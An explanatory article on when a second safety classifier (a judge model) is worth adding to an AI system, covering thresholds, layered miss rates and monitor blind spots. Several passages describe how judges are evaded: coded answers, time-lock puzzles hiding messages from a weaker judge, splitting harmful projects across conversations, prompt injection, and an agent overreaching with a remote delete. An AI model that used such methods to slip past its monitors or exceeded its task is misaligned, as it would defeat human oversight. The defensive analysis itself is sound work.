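# When an AI system needs a judge model: testing whether a second safety classifier earns its cost

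## What a judge model does and what it means to need one

A judge model is a second AI model that reads a main model's inputs or outputs and returns a verdict on whether they are safe. Companies train their language models to refuse harmful requests, and in the simplest deployments that training is the only safeguard, but it sometimes fails. A user can word a request so that the model answers anyway (a jailbreak), and an agent, meaning a model that runs commands and calls tools, can do damage that nobody asked for. A judge is meant to catch such cases. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* calls it "a tax on every request" because it does no part of the user's task. That comparison was made in partnership with NVIDIA, which publishes such models itself. Whether a judge makes a system safer depends on what the rest of the system already stops.

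### Where a judge can stand

A judge can check the request before the main model runs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open model that does this, and its verdict helps a system decide whether to allow, block, log, reroute or escalate a request. Blocking a request at this point also avoids running the main model. But a judge at this stage can't check the answer, and a harmless-looking request can lead to a harmful answer. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) therefore built a companion model that checks the answer. It gives each token (the word-pieces that a language model generates one at a time) a probability of being unsafe, so the system can stop the answer partway. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for small language models, likewise separates the decision to admit a request from the decision to release the answer.

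A third option is to read the request and answer together in a single call. Some answers make no sense without the request. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, ran separate classifiers on requests and answers. They had to train the request classifier to block attempts to arrange a coded answer, because the answer classifier could not have interpreted it.

Suppose a user uploads a blood-test report to a chat assistant and asks what one raised value means, and the system has one judge before the main model and another after it. The first judge checks the question and the file. In some products it checks more than that. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also runs its checks for Claude Fable on memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The judge gives the request a score, say 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which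 is below the operator's cut-off of 0.5, so the request goes through. The main model could still refuse, but it answers. The second judge scores the answer as it is being written, no score reaches the cut-off, and the user gets the explanation. If a score had reached the cut-off at the fortieth word, the answer would have stopped there. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard a partial answer like this and explains how to retry the request on another model.

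An agent's danger often lies in the commands it runs, so the judge has to check a command before it is executed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for its coding agent. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched a pattern and issued a delete. Auto mode lets file reads and edits inside the project folder run unchecked. A remote delete is neither, so it goes to a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because a persuasive rationalisation could sway the verdict. The classifier blocks the delete because the request was vague and the loss irreversible.

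Several kinds of component can fill these positions. A guard model is a language model trained specifically to classify safety. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guard models at 1 to 9 billion parameters and traces the pattern to Llama Guard, which takes a text and a list of hazard categories and outputs the categories the text violates. A prompted general model is an ordinary chat model with written instructions to do the same job. Writing instructions takes less work than training, though OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the company's own model that reasons from a written policy. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. Fixed rules are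 not judges because they involve no model, but they can do some of the same work. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a layer of 174 text patterns alongside four prompted judges.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

The judge either flags a real threat (a catch) or passes it (a miss), and either flags a harmless case (a false alarm) or passes it (a correct pass). The miss rate is the share of real threats that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The share of flags that are genuine depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real threats.

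Most judges produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold at which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more threats but raises more false alarms. Auto mode has a similar trade-off between its two stages of checking. A fast yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On its own, the filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. With the second stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The second stage can only release what the first has flagged, so it could not have increased false alarms or reduced misses. The size of the change in misses is much less certain, because the 17% miss rate represents only nine of 52 actions and has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to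 30%.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits, including at most half a percentage point of extra false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They then tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better judge, and published improvements often combine a better judge with a new threshold. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested with paid attackers refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, while a later version added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals. Between the two versions, the team reset the thresholds, widened its description of harmless content, extended its training data and narrowed the subject from weapons of mass destruction in general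 to chemical weapons. On the original subject, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 44%.

Some operators accept false alarms on purpose. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely benign, because it thought missing a harmful one could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten set of rules and a retrained classifier later cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use biology, but gives no figure for this.

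### What the system does with a flag

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists three responses to activity that looks unsafe: block the output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate for enforcement. The effect of a false alarm depends on the response. A blocked chat user gets no answer, whereas in auto mode the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another route after one retry. Auto mode brings in the human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

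Switching a flagged request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a poorer one. Fable 5's biology flags send the request to Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the same arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose high-risk traffic goes to GPT-5.2. This works as a safeguard only where the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability, since otherwise the weaker model can give the same harmful help.

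Escalation hands the case to a person. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that access to its cyber models may be limited while activity is under review, and that legitimate security work will sometimes trigger this. A fixed rule can also escalate. Anthropic lets auto mode users list commands that always need human approval, regardless of what the classifier would have decided. Escalation also makes a judge's errors harder to count. In Yang's tests, one judge returned "review" for 47 of 560 actions that should have been blocked. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those results were counted as catches or misses. The right count depends on whether someone competent is available to review the cases.

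The system that acts on the classifier's verdict can fail too. One of the paid attackers working against Sharma and colleagues' prototype seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The cause was a deployment fault that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier flagged the answer.

### Need as a comparison of two systems

Whether a system needs a judge depends on the whole system, not only on the judge's miss rate. The test is to run the same system with and without the judge against a named threat. If *m* is the share of that threat that gets through, the judge's benefit is *m* without the judge minus *m* with it. The judge also adds false alarms, delay and expense. A system needs the judge for that threat when the benefit is worth these drawbacks and no other change would bring the same benefit with smaller ones.

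Sharma and colleagues ran this comparison on jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Adding classifiers on both requests and answers cut that to about 5%, while increasing refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. These results strongly support using those classifiers on that model, which dates from 2024. The team also added the layers one at a time on a sample of prompts from the earlier paid attacks. Attack success was about 14% with only the model's own refusals, 2% with a classifier on the request, and 0.5% with another on the answer. The second classifier's effect looks minor only because it was added second. If testers had added it first, they would have credited it with part of the fall from 14% to 2%.

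The value of adding a judge depends as much on the baseline as on the judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command among routine permission prompts. The testers refused 143 of the commands, the classifier blocked 937, and 110 got past both. Adding the classifier to human approval would therefore cut the misses from 910 to 110, while adding human approval to the classifier would cut them only from 116 to 110. These are Anthropic's own figures for its own product, and the testers may have been unusually careless because they were in a practice environment with none of their own work at stake. The programmer Simon Willison, who finds the case against constant approval prompts convincing, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier.

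The same classifier added almost nothing against prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, tested these attacks on three recent Claude models. None succeeded with auto mode on, but the average success rate was only 0.09% with no added safeguards. The attackers had tuned their attempts against an older Claude model, so the classifier might help more against attacks aimed at the newer ones. On this evidence, though, a team worried only about prompt injection would reduce the average success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

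An invented example shows how misleading a judge's own score can be. A team collects 1,000 attempts at one kind of harm, and its existing layers stop 950 of them. Judge A catches the same 950. Judge B catches only 600, including 35 of the 50 that the existing layers miss.

| System | Caught | Missed | Added by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing layers, no judge | 950 | 50 | |
| Judge A tested alone | 950 | 50 | |
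| Existing layers with judge A | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Judge B tested alone | 600 | 400 | |
| Existing layers with judge B | 985 | 15 | 35 |

Judge A would win any comparison of detection rates, but the team would pay for it and be no safer. Yang saw something similar with a rule layer instead of a judge. Adding a pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when Yang put the improved layer on top of three judges, it stopped the same threats as the old one, because the judges already covered everything the new rules added. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of threats by itself, yet it caught a few that the judges had let through.

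### What the decision turns on

A comparison is worth running only if the judge can detect the threat from what it can see. Auto mode's classifier does not read the results of the agent's commands, so if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. If the judge can detect the threat, the next step is to establish its added coverage, meaning the threats it catches that every other layer misses.

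The judge's benefits must also outweigh its drawbacks, and a badly placed judge can make results worse. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system for checking agent actions. Its first version used fixed rules and an optional judge. Keeping that judge on all the time lowered accuracy to 88.0% and raised false positives from 2.3% to 9.0%. The later version still starts from fixed rules but lets the judge escalate a case only when its confidence is high. On 630 test actions, adding this judge cut misses from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false positives at 2.1%. Yang's project wrote both the system and the test cases, so the figures may overstate its performance, but the contrast with the always-on judge shows that results depend heavily on when a judge is allowed to act.

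Finally, something cheaper might work as well. One option is a smaller judge. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a classifier of 395 million parameters matched much larger models that reason before their verdict, at about a hundredth of the running cost. A rule can also be enough if the danger shows in the wording of a command. But rules can't separate a harmful action from a harmless one that looks just like it, as when the same query serves either debugging or theft. The cloud rules that Yang wrote for *AgentTrust* raised overall accuracy on unfamiliar cases from 48% to 56%, but brought no improvement in the categories where harmful and harmless actions look alike. Four prompted judges reached about 84% to 85% overall on the same unfamiliar cases.

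## What makes a judge unable to detect a threat

A judge can separate threats from harmless cases only if the two differ in something it reads. Suppose 200 people send a chat assistant the same question about a virus, and ten of them plan to do harm. A judge that reads only the question gives all 200 the same score, so it can either flag everyone and raise 190 false alarms or flag nobody and miss all ten. Changing the threshold or using a larger judge can't separate the ten from the rest.

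The usual measure of separation is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every threat scores higher than every harmless case, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The judge in the example has an AUC of exactly 0.5. Most failing judges have an AUC between 0.5 and 1, and the cause of the failure can't be determined from the AUC alone. The judge may lack a fact, misunderstand the text, or face data unlike anything in its training. The operator may never have decided what counts as a threat, or an attacker may have written the text to influence the verdict. A better judge fixes only some of these failures.

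### Information the judge never receives

In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, as Gounder recounted in *Anthropic report* (2026). Single requests in this field often look legitimate. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing a New York Times account, describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which can have a proper scientific purpose. Anthropic closed the accounts without establishing what the researchers intended, acting on the combination of a sensitive subject and signs of concealment. One researcher, for instance, had connected from an unsupported region through servers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. A judge that reads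 one request at a time does not have this connection and account information.

*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biology classifier did flag the grant proposal and that Claude refused. The user then tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs. The classifier could identify the proposal's subject but not its purpose. Neither article gives the number of requests that passed unflagged, so we can't estimate a miss rate from these cases.

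A user can also spread a project over several conversations. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case, in which a harmful result consists of parts and a structure that joins them. A user who already knows the structure needs only the parts, and can request each one in a separate conversation where it is harmless by itself. The judge can then classify every part correctly and still fail to block the harmful result.

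How much this matters depends on what the user already knows. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model that outputs single letters has technically supplied every part of any forbidden text, but a user who can put the letters in order already has the text. Getting the parts separately is most useful to people with enough expertise to join them. This fits the Anthropic cases. Leong reports that the company's head of threat intelligence saw the danger in incremental, specialised help and rarely in open requests for a weapon.

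Sometimes the system has the missing information, but the judge cannot accept it as input. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) could not score two guard models, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard, on attacks against agents because neither accepts a description of the tools an agent can call. Supplying the information doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. A prompted Llama-3.1-8B could process the same attacks but caught 21.5% of them, while a probe reading that model's activations caught 91.5%, with slightly fewer false alarms overall.

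An operator can test for missing information by giving a human expert exactly what the judge receives, cut off at the same length, for a mixture of missed threats and harmless look-alikes. If the expert can't tell them apart, a better judge probably can't either, although a model may pick up a pattern that people overlook. The operator then adds one item at a time, such as the account's history or the uploaded image, until the expert can, which identifies the information the judge lacks.

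The reverse check removes something the judge already receives. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to harm that arises from an image and a text together when each looks harmless alone. The researchers trained small classifiers on the internal activations of two models that read images. One classifier, on Qwen3.5, gave the original pairs an average probability of 0.81 of being this kind of harm and 0.82 without the image, so it was relying on the text. On LlavaGuard, the researchers isolated the part of the activations that depends on image and text in combination, and the probability fell from 0.86 to 0.02 without the image. A team that pays for a judge able to read images can run the same comparison in an afternoon.

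### Text the judge cannot follow

A judge is usually smaller than the model it guards, so the main model may be able to handle a language, technical field, long document or format that the judge cannot. For example, Sharma and colleagues worried about coded answers that the main model could write but the answer classifier could not decode.

Published scores reveal little about such gaps. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared several guard models on single, cleanly formatted English requests and acknowledged that other languages and longer conversations remain untested. A product that serves customers in Polish or accepts 200-page contracts needs its own test results.

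To test a judge for gaps in competence, a team can take threats that the judge catches in short, plain English and produce versions in each language, length and file type that the product supports. It should first ask the main model to summarise each version and discard those the model can't follow, since they pose little danger. If the judge's catch rate is lower on the remaining versions, it has a gap in competence. The team also has to convert harmless cases in the same way, because a judge that flags everything unfamiliar would keep its catch rate and appear to have no gap.

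One remedy is to use a more capable judge. The other is to stop the main model from accepting what the judge can't read, for example by limiting the product to certain languages or file types. Some users lose a feature, but this closes the gap however capable the judge is.

### What the impossibility results prove

Two theoretical works argue that some gaps will remain however good the judge becomes. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from a judge that runs much faster than the main model. Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but that takes everyone else a set amount of computing to open. The best-known version uses the function

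f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square r over and over, t times in a row, and extra processors don't speed this up.

The proof constructs a model that solves such puzzles and follows the message inside. It also constructs a source of prompts that contain puzzles but look statistically like innocent prompts. The judge has too little time to solve a puzzle, so it can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, while the model has enough time and acts on the harmful message. One condition is that innocent prompts vary a great deal. If only a handful of prompts were permitted, a judge could check each request against a list.

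Ball and colleagues justify the weaker judge by arguing that an operator with an equally powerful and trustworthy judge would use it in place of the main model. Deployments don't always follow that logic; Anthropic's auto mode, for example, runs its classifier on a full Claude model. But the theorem concerns computing time, not model size, and a judge that gives a one-word verdict does far less computing than a model of the same size that reasons for thousands of words. The theorem can therefore still apply to a system with a large judge.

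Two further theorems cover judges more powerful than the main model, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a secret key they share or a public key attached to the model. For answers, Ball and colleagues construct a definition of harm under which recognising a harmful answer requires solving a puzzle. They point out that where harm is easy to recognise, a filter on answers is easy to build. The theorem is therefore relevant to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

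All of these theorems show that such a model can exist, but none shows that a model now on sale behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their construction may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have turned out to be real before. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked like a theoretical edge case. That precedent is a good reason not to promise certainty, but it doesn't indicate how likely any particular model is to have the flaw.

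Glukhov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by two other routes. The first is Rice's theorem, from 1953, which shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour belongs to some permitted set. A judge that must rule on arbitrary code will therefore get some of it wrong. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem technically applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they add that decades of malware detection suggest the problem is also hard on real ones.

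Their second route does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the main model can rewrite its answer under any reversible code the user specifies, that the judge receives only the answer and no information about which code the user has, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden. For any forbidden answer and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second. The permitted answer might therefore be the forbidden one in coded form, so the judge would have to forbid it too. Since this applies to every permitted answer, the judge must permit everything or nothing.

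The conclusion holds only if the judge must forbid every answer that could be harmful content in disguise. An operator works with probabilities, and an explanation of a blood test is almost certainly not a disguise. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result does not apply to a judge that sees the request as well as the answer, although the problems with programs and split projects remain. Sharma and colleagues use a request classifier in this way to defend against coded answers.

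Let *u* be the share of real threats that look identical to harmless cases, and *f* the judge's false-positive rate. The judge flags those threats only as often as it flags harmless cases, so its miss rate can't fall below *u*(1 − *f*). If *u* is 2% and *f* is 0.5%, the floor is 1.99%. Both works show that *u* can be above zero, but neither estimates it for ordinary traffic. Their results are compatible with the large fall in jailbreaks that Sharma and colleagues measured. The theorems are a reason to keep some other control behind the judge wherever a single miss would be intolerable.

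### Data unlike the training set

A judge can have the right information and enough ability and still fail because it learned patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained probes on the activations of four language models. The usual test mixes all the datasets and sets aside a random part for scoring. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest and scored the probe on the missing one, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

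The random split is too easy because many public datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can do well by learning which dataset a prompt came from, and Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify the dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. The lesson "this looks like an office email, so it is harmless" works until office emails come from somewhere new. With part of a collection of Enron company emails in its training data, the Llama probe raised false alarms on about 0.8% of the remaining emails. With the whole collection left out, the figure was 17.4%. (The two figures come from different samples of the emails.)

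The drop varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one deployment. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed dataset, but it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on agents, while probes on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them. None of the seven standard corrections Fomin tried came close to eliminating the gap.

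Fomin trained these probes, so the drop may be larger or smaller for commercial guard models. But two ready-made prompt injection detectors also did badly on the same collection. One caught 8% of the injections planted in outside material. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Park and colleagues found an even steeper drop on LlavaGuard, where the accuracy of one of their classifiers fell from 91.3% on a random split to 33.4% on groups of examples left out of training. There are three possible labels, so guessing would score about the same if they were equally common.

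A confident miss does more damage than an uncertain one, because a system can send uncertain cases to a second check. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, trained lightweight classifiers that score a prompt by the words and letter sequences in it. On attacks from familiar sources, the best of them matched a much larger model. On five unfamiliar sources, the classifiers passed 72% of attacks with high confidence, so those attacks were never sent to the larger model for a second check. Words that had not appeared in training carried almost no weight, and prompts without suspicious words were scored as safe. A team can check for confident misses by listing the judge's scores on the attacks it missed. If most scores are just below the threshold, lowering the threshold or adding a second check will recover many of those attacks. If most are near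 zero, the team needs different training data or a different judge.

The harmless requests in a test set matter as much as the threats. Llorente-Saguer tested guard models on 670 harmful requests from three public collections and on two sets of harmless requests, one of 500 everyday instructions and one of 250 safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Each pairing of a harmful collection with a harmless set used the threshold at which the judge would flag 1% of the harmless requests. The ranges below span the three harmful collections.

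| Judge | Catch rate against everyday instructions | Catch rate against safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 80.0–95.4% | 14.5–30.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 94.4–98.5% | 86.9–92.5% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 99.7–100% | 97.5–99.2% |
| Latent Guard (a probe) | 49.1–75.7% | 31.0–60.5% |
| Llorente-Saguer's own probe, average of 12 models | 59.6–86.7% | 76.9–94.1% |

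The harmful requests are the same in both columns. ShieldGemma gave many of the safe look-alikes high scores, so keeping its false alarms at 1% required a much higher threshold, which most of the harmful requests did not reach. At the original threshold, it would have caught as many threats as before but raised far more false alarms. The problem is easy to miss in its overall AUC, which still looks respectable at 0.939.

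WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 performed well on the same text, so the text contained enough information and the limitation was in ShieldGemma. The probe did better against the look-alikes, so how hard a harmless set is depends on the judge. The precise figures should be treated with some caution because one per cent of 250 questions is two or three questions, which means a few odd cases set the threshold. The collections are also public, and some guard models may have been trained on similar examples.

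Before running these tests, Llorente-Saguer found that every harmful request from one collection ended in a full stop, while almost none of the everyday instructions did. A rule based only on the final punctuation mark reached an AUC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation from every request. Anyone who builds a test set can check for such shortcuts in minutes by trying to separate threats from harmless cases using only length, punctuation or file source. If that works, the test set can't show whether a judge detects danger.

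A team that trains its own judge can repeat Fomin's test, leaving out one source at a time. A team that buys a judge usually doesn't know what it was trained on, so the team needs cases from its own product to test the judge. These include harmless requests that resemble the threats the team is worried about, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a security engineer's question about malware.

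### Labels that people dispute

Some errors disappear when the operator decides what it wants. If one reviewer labels a question about lock-picking a threat and another labels it harmless, no judge can agree with both. Suppose that each of two reviewers applies the policy correctly with probability *q*, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

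*a* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If the two reviewers agree on 82% of cases, *q* is 0.9, so a perfect judge scored against one reviewer's labels would seem to be wrong 10% of the time. Real disagreements cluster around a few kinds of case, so the formula gives only a rough ceiling on the judge's measured accuracy.

Few studies have directly measured how far such disputes limit guard models. The nearest evidence comes from Fomin, who gave Llama-3.1-8B four sets of instructions for judging the same 10,054 prompts. The share of planted instructions that it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The wording with the highest catch rate told the model to act as a security analyst, and with it the model flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. Much of the range therefore reflects a greater tendency to flag any text, harmful or not. Still, a detection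 rate measured with only one wording mostly reflects the choice of wording.

Before concluding that the judge is at fault, the operator can have two people separately label the same few hundred cases using only the written policy. The sample should include many borderline cases, because nearly all random traffic is plainly harmless and reviewers will agree on it. The operator then rewrites the policy where the reviewers disagreed and repeats the exercise with new cases. If agreement rises, the policy was at fault. If the reviewers keep asking who the user is or what the request is for, the problem is again missing information. The chikungunya proposal is an example, because a clearer definition of dangerous research would not have revealed the scientist's purpose. An operator can still settle such cases with a fixed rule. Leong reports that Anthropic's newest models reject all dual-use biology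 requests, which removes the dispute but leaves some legitimate researchers without an answer.

### Text written to sway the judge

When a judge reads a request, a web page or a tool's output, an attacker has often written the text. If the judge is a language model, the attacker may be able to manipulate its verdict through the same text it uses as evidence. Training can make a judge less susceptible to this. The operator can also withhold text from the judge, as Anthropic does when it hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

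Withholding text from the judge may also withhold a fact it needs, as with the job numbers that auto mode's classifier can't check. It is often best to pass on the facts without the prose, such as the file's name and owner, taken directly from the operating system.

A simple way to test a judge is to keep the dangerous action fixed, vary only the surrounding text that an outsider could have written, and count how often the verdict changes. If the verdict changes, the judge has a weakness, even if nobody has tried to exploit it yet. A stable verdict is weaker evidence that the judge is robust, because a determined attacker will try far more variations than the test contains.

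### Which limits a better judge removes

A judge's misses can call for quite different spending, so it helps to sort them before choosing a new judge. In the invented example below, a team takes 80 threats that its judge missed, mixes them with harmless look-alikes, and asks who can tell the two apart. Without the look-alikes, a reviewer who called everything a threat would get a perfect score.

| Who can separate the threats from the look-alikes | Missed threats | What would help |
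|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge with the same input | 30 | Replacing the judge |
| A human expert with the same input, but not the stronger judge | 12 | Training examples from this field, or human review |
| The expert, but only with the account's history and earlier sessions | 25 | A check that covers whole accounts |
| Nobody, even with everything the operator holds | 13 | A limit on what the user or agent can do |

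The stronger judge would recover 30 of the 80 misses, and even an ideal judge of single requests would probably recover only about 42. This team could learn little about the other 38 from a supplier's claim to have halved the miss rate on a public benchmark.

Checking whole accounts doesn't fully solve the problem, because several people can share one account. According to Tom's Guide, some requests in the Anthropic cases came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Such a platform's history mixes the work of people with different purposes.

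When nobody can identify a threat, the operator has to choose a control that works without judging intent. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing access control from computer security, where the operator decides in advance which users and sources to trust and limits what the others can reach. Anthropic did something similar with accounts it found suspicious. Leong reports that, besides banning some users, it restricted others to older and less capable models, which reduced the help they could get whether or not they meant harm.

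## How much a judge catches that the other layers miss

A judge adds nothing by detecting a threat that another layer would have stopped anyway. The main model's own refusals are often the largest such layer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven open models, and at least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe. At that rate, 1,000 malicious prompts produce at most 70 harmful answers. If a request judge flags 950 of those prompts, at least 880 of the flags are on prompts the model would have handled safely. With that same 95% catch rate, the judge could prevent all 70 harmful answers, or only 20 if its 50 misses all fall among the prompts that produce them.

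The prompts that draw harmful answers also differ from model to model. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew one from any of the seven models, and only 3.5% of those drew one from all seven. The same work also tested judges fine-tuned to decide whether the whole exchange was harmful. On a measure that combines precision and catch rate, where 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.885 when judges read the answer and 0.51 when they read only the prompt. The seven models are small and the prompts are single questions, so the 93% doesn't apply to every system. The jailbreaks that Sharma and colleagues ran against Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers, which left far more for a judge to catch.

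### The arithmetic of two layers

Two layers' errors are independent if a threat that gets past one is no more or less likely to get past the other. In that case, if one layer misses a share *p₁* of threats and the other misses *p₂*, both miss a share *p₁p₂*. Two such layers that each miss 10% of threats miss 1% together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this result depends on independence. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail at once in one case in ten billion. If the ten always fail in the same cases, they all fail at once 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

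Multiplying the layers' miss rates is still a reasonable first estimate, because it exposes threats that only one layer can detect. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through an example with invented detection rates. For an attack typed into the chat, the model refuses 60%, a request classifier stops 70% and an answer filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, gets through. The same three layers let through 42% of attacks that hide an instruction in a retrieved document, which the request classifier never reads. None of the three stops a user from retrieving someone else's file; preventing that requires access control on the documents. Darapaneni and colleagues add that multiplying is unreliable when layers share a blind spot. If neither the request classifier nor the answer filter can parse Telugu written in Latin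 letters, the miss rates measured in English don't apply to a user who writes that way.

To allow for overlap, we need one more number. Let *φ* be the correlation between the two layers' misses across the same set of threats. It is 0 when the misses are independent, positive when the layers tend to miss the same threats, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. The joint miss rate is then

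*p₁p₂* + *φ*·√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)·*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)).

The first term is the independent prediction. The second is the covariance of the misses, which equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. Correlation does more damage the better the layers are:

| Correlation of misses (*φ*) | Joint miss rate, two layers missing 10% each | Joint miss rate, two layers missing 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
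| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the weaker pair's joint miss rate and multiplies the stronger pair's by eleven.

The benefit of adding the second layer is

*p₁* × (1 − Pr[second misses, given first misses]).

The second layer's added coverage is the share of all threats that it catches after the first layer misses them. This depends on the second layer's miss rate on the threats that got past the first, which can be far higher than its miss rate on threats in general. Sharma and colleagues found that attack success fell from 2% to 0.5% when they added the answer classifier, so it let through about a quarter of the attacks that the request classifier had missed. A team can measure this rate directly by running a candidate judge on the threats that its current system lets through.

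*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives both formulas and describes two limits. The joint-miss formula assumes that both layers receive the same input, but in a deployed system an earlier layer may change the input to a later one. Also, *φ* can't reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal, so a low value doesn't always mean little overlap.

In Anthropic's test of Claude Code users, *φ* makes the testers' and the classifier's errors look more independent than they were. The 1,053 testers missed 910 planted commands, the classifier missed 116, and both missed 110. Independent errors would have left about 100 commands missed by both, and complete overlap would have left 116, so the observed 110 is closer to complete overlap. The correlation is only 0.09, but the highest possible value with miss rates this far apart is 0.14.

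### Two judges, and a judge with a rule layer

Yang's study of stacked safeguards measured this overlap on 1,119 labelled agent actions, such as shell commands and database operations. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block, 379 were harmless, and 180 deserved only a warning and were left out of the error counts. The stack had the rule layer of 174 text patterns and four prompted judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The judges saw each action without its human-written description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the correct label.

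Opus missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. An operator already using Opus as the judge could add either Haiku or the rule layer.

| Layer added to Opus | Its own misses | Expected joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 59 (10.5%) | 6 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |
| Rule layer | 75 (13.4%) | 8 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |

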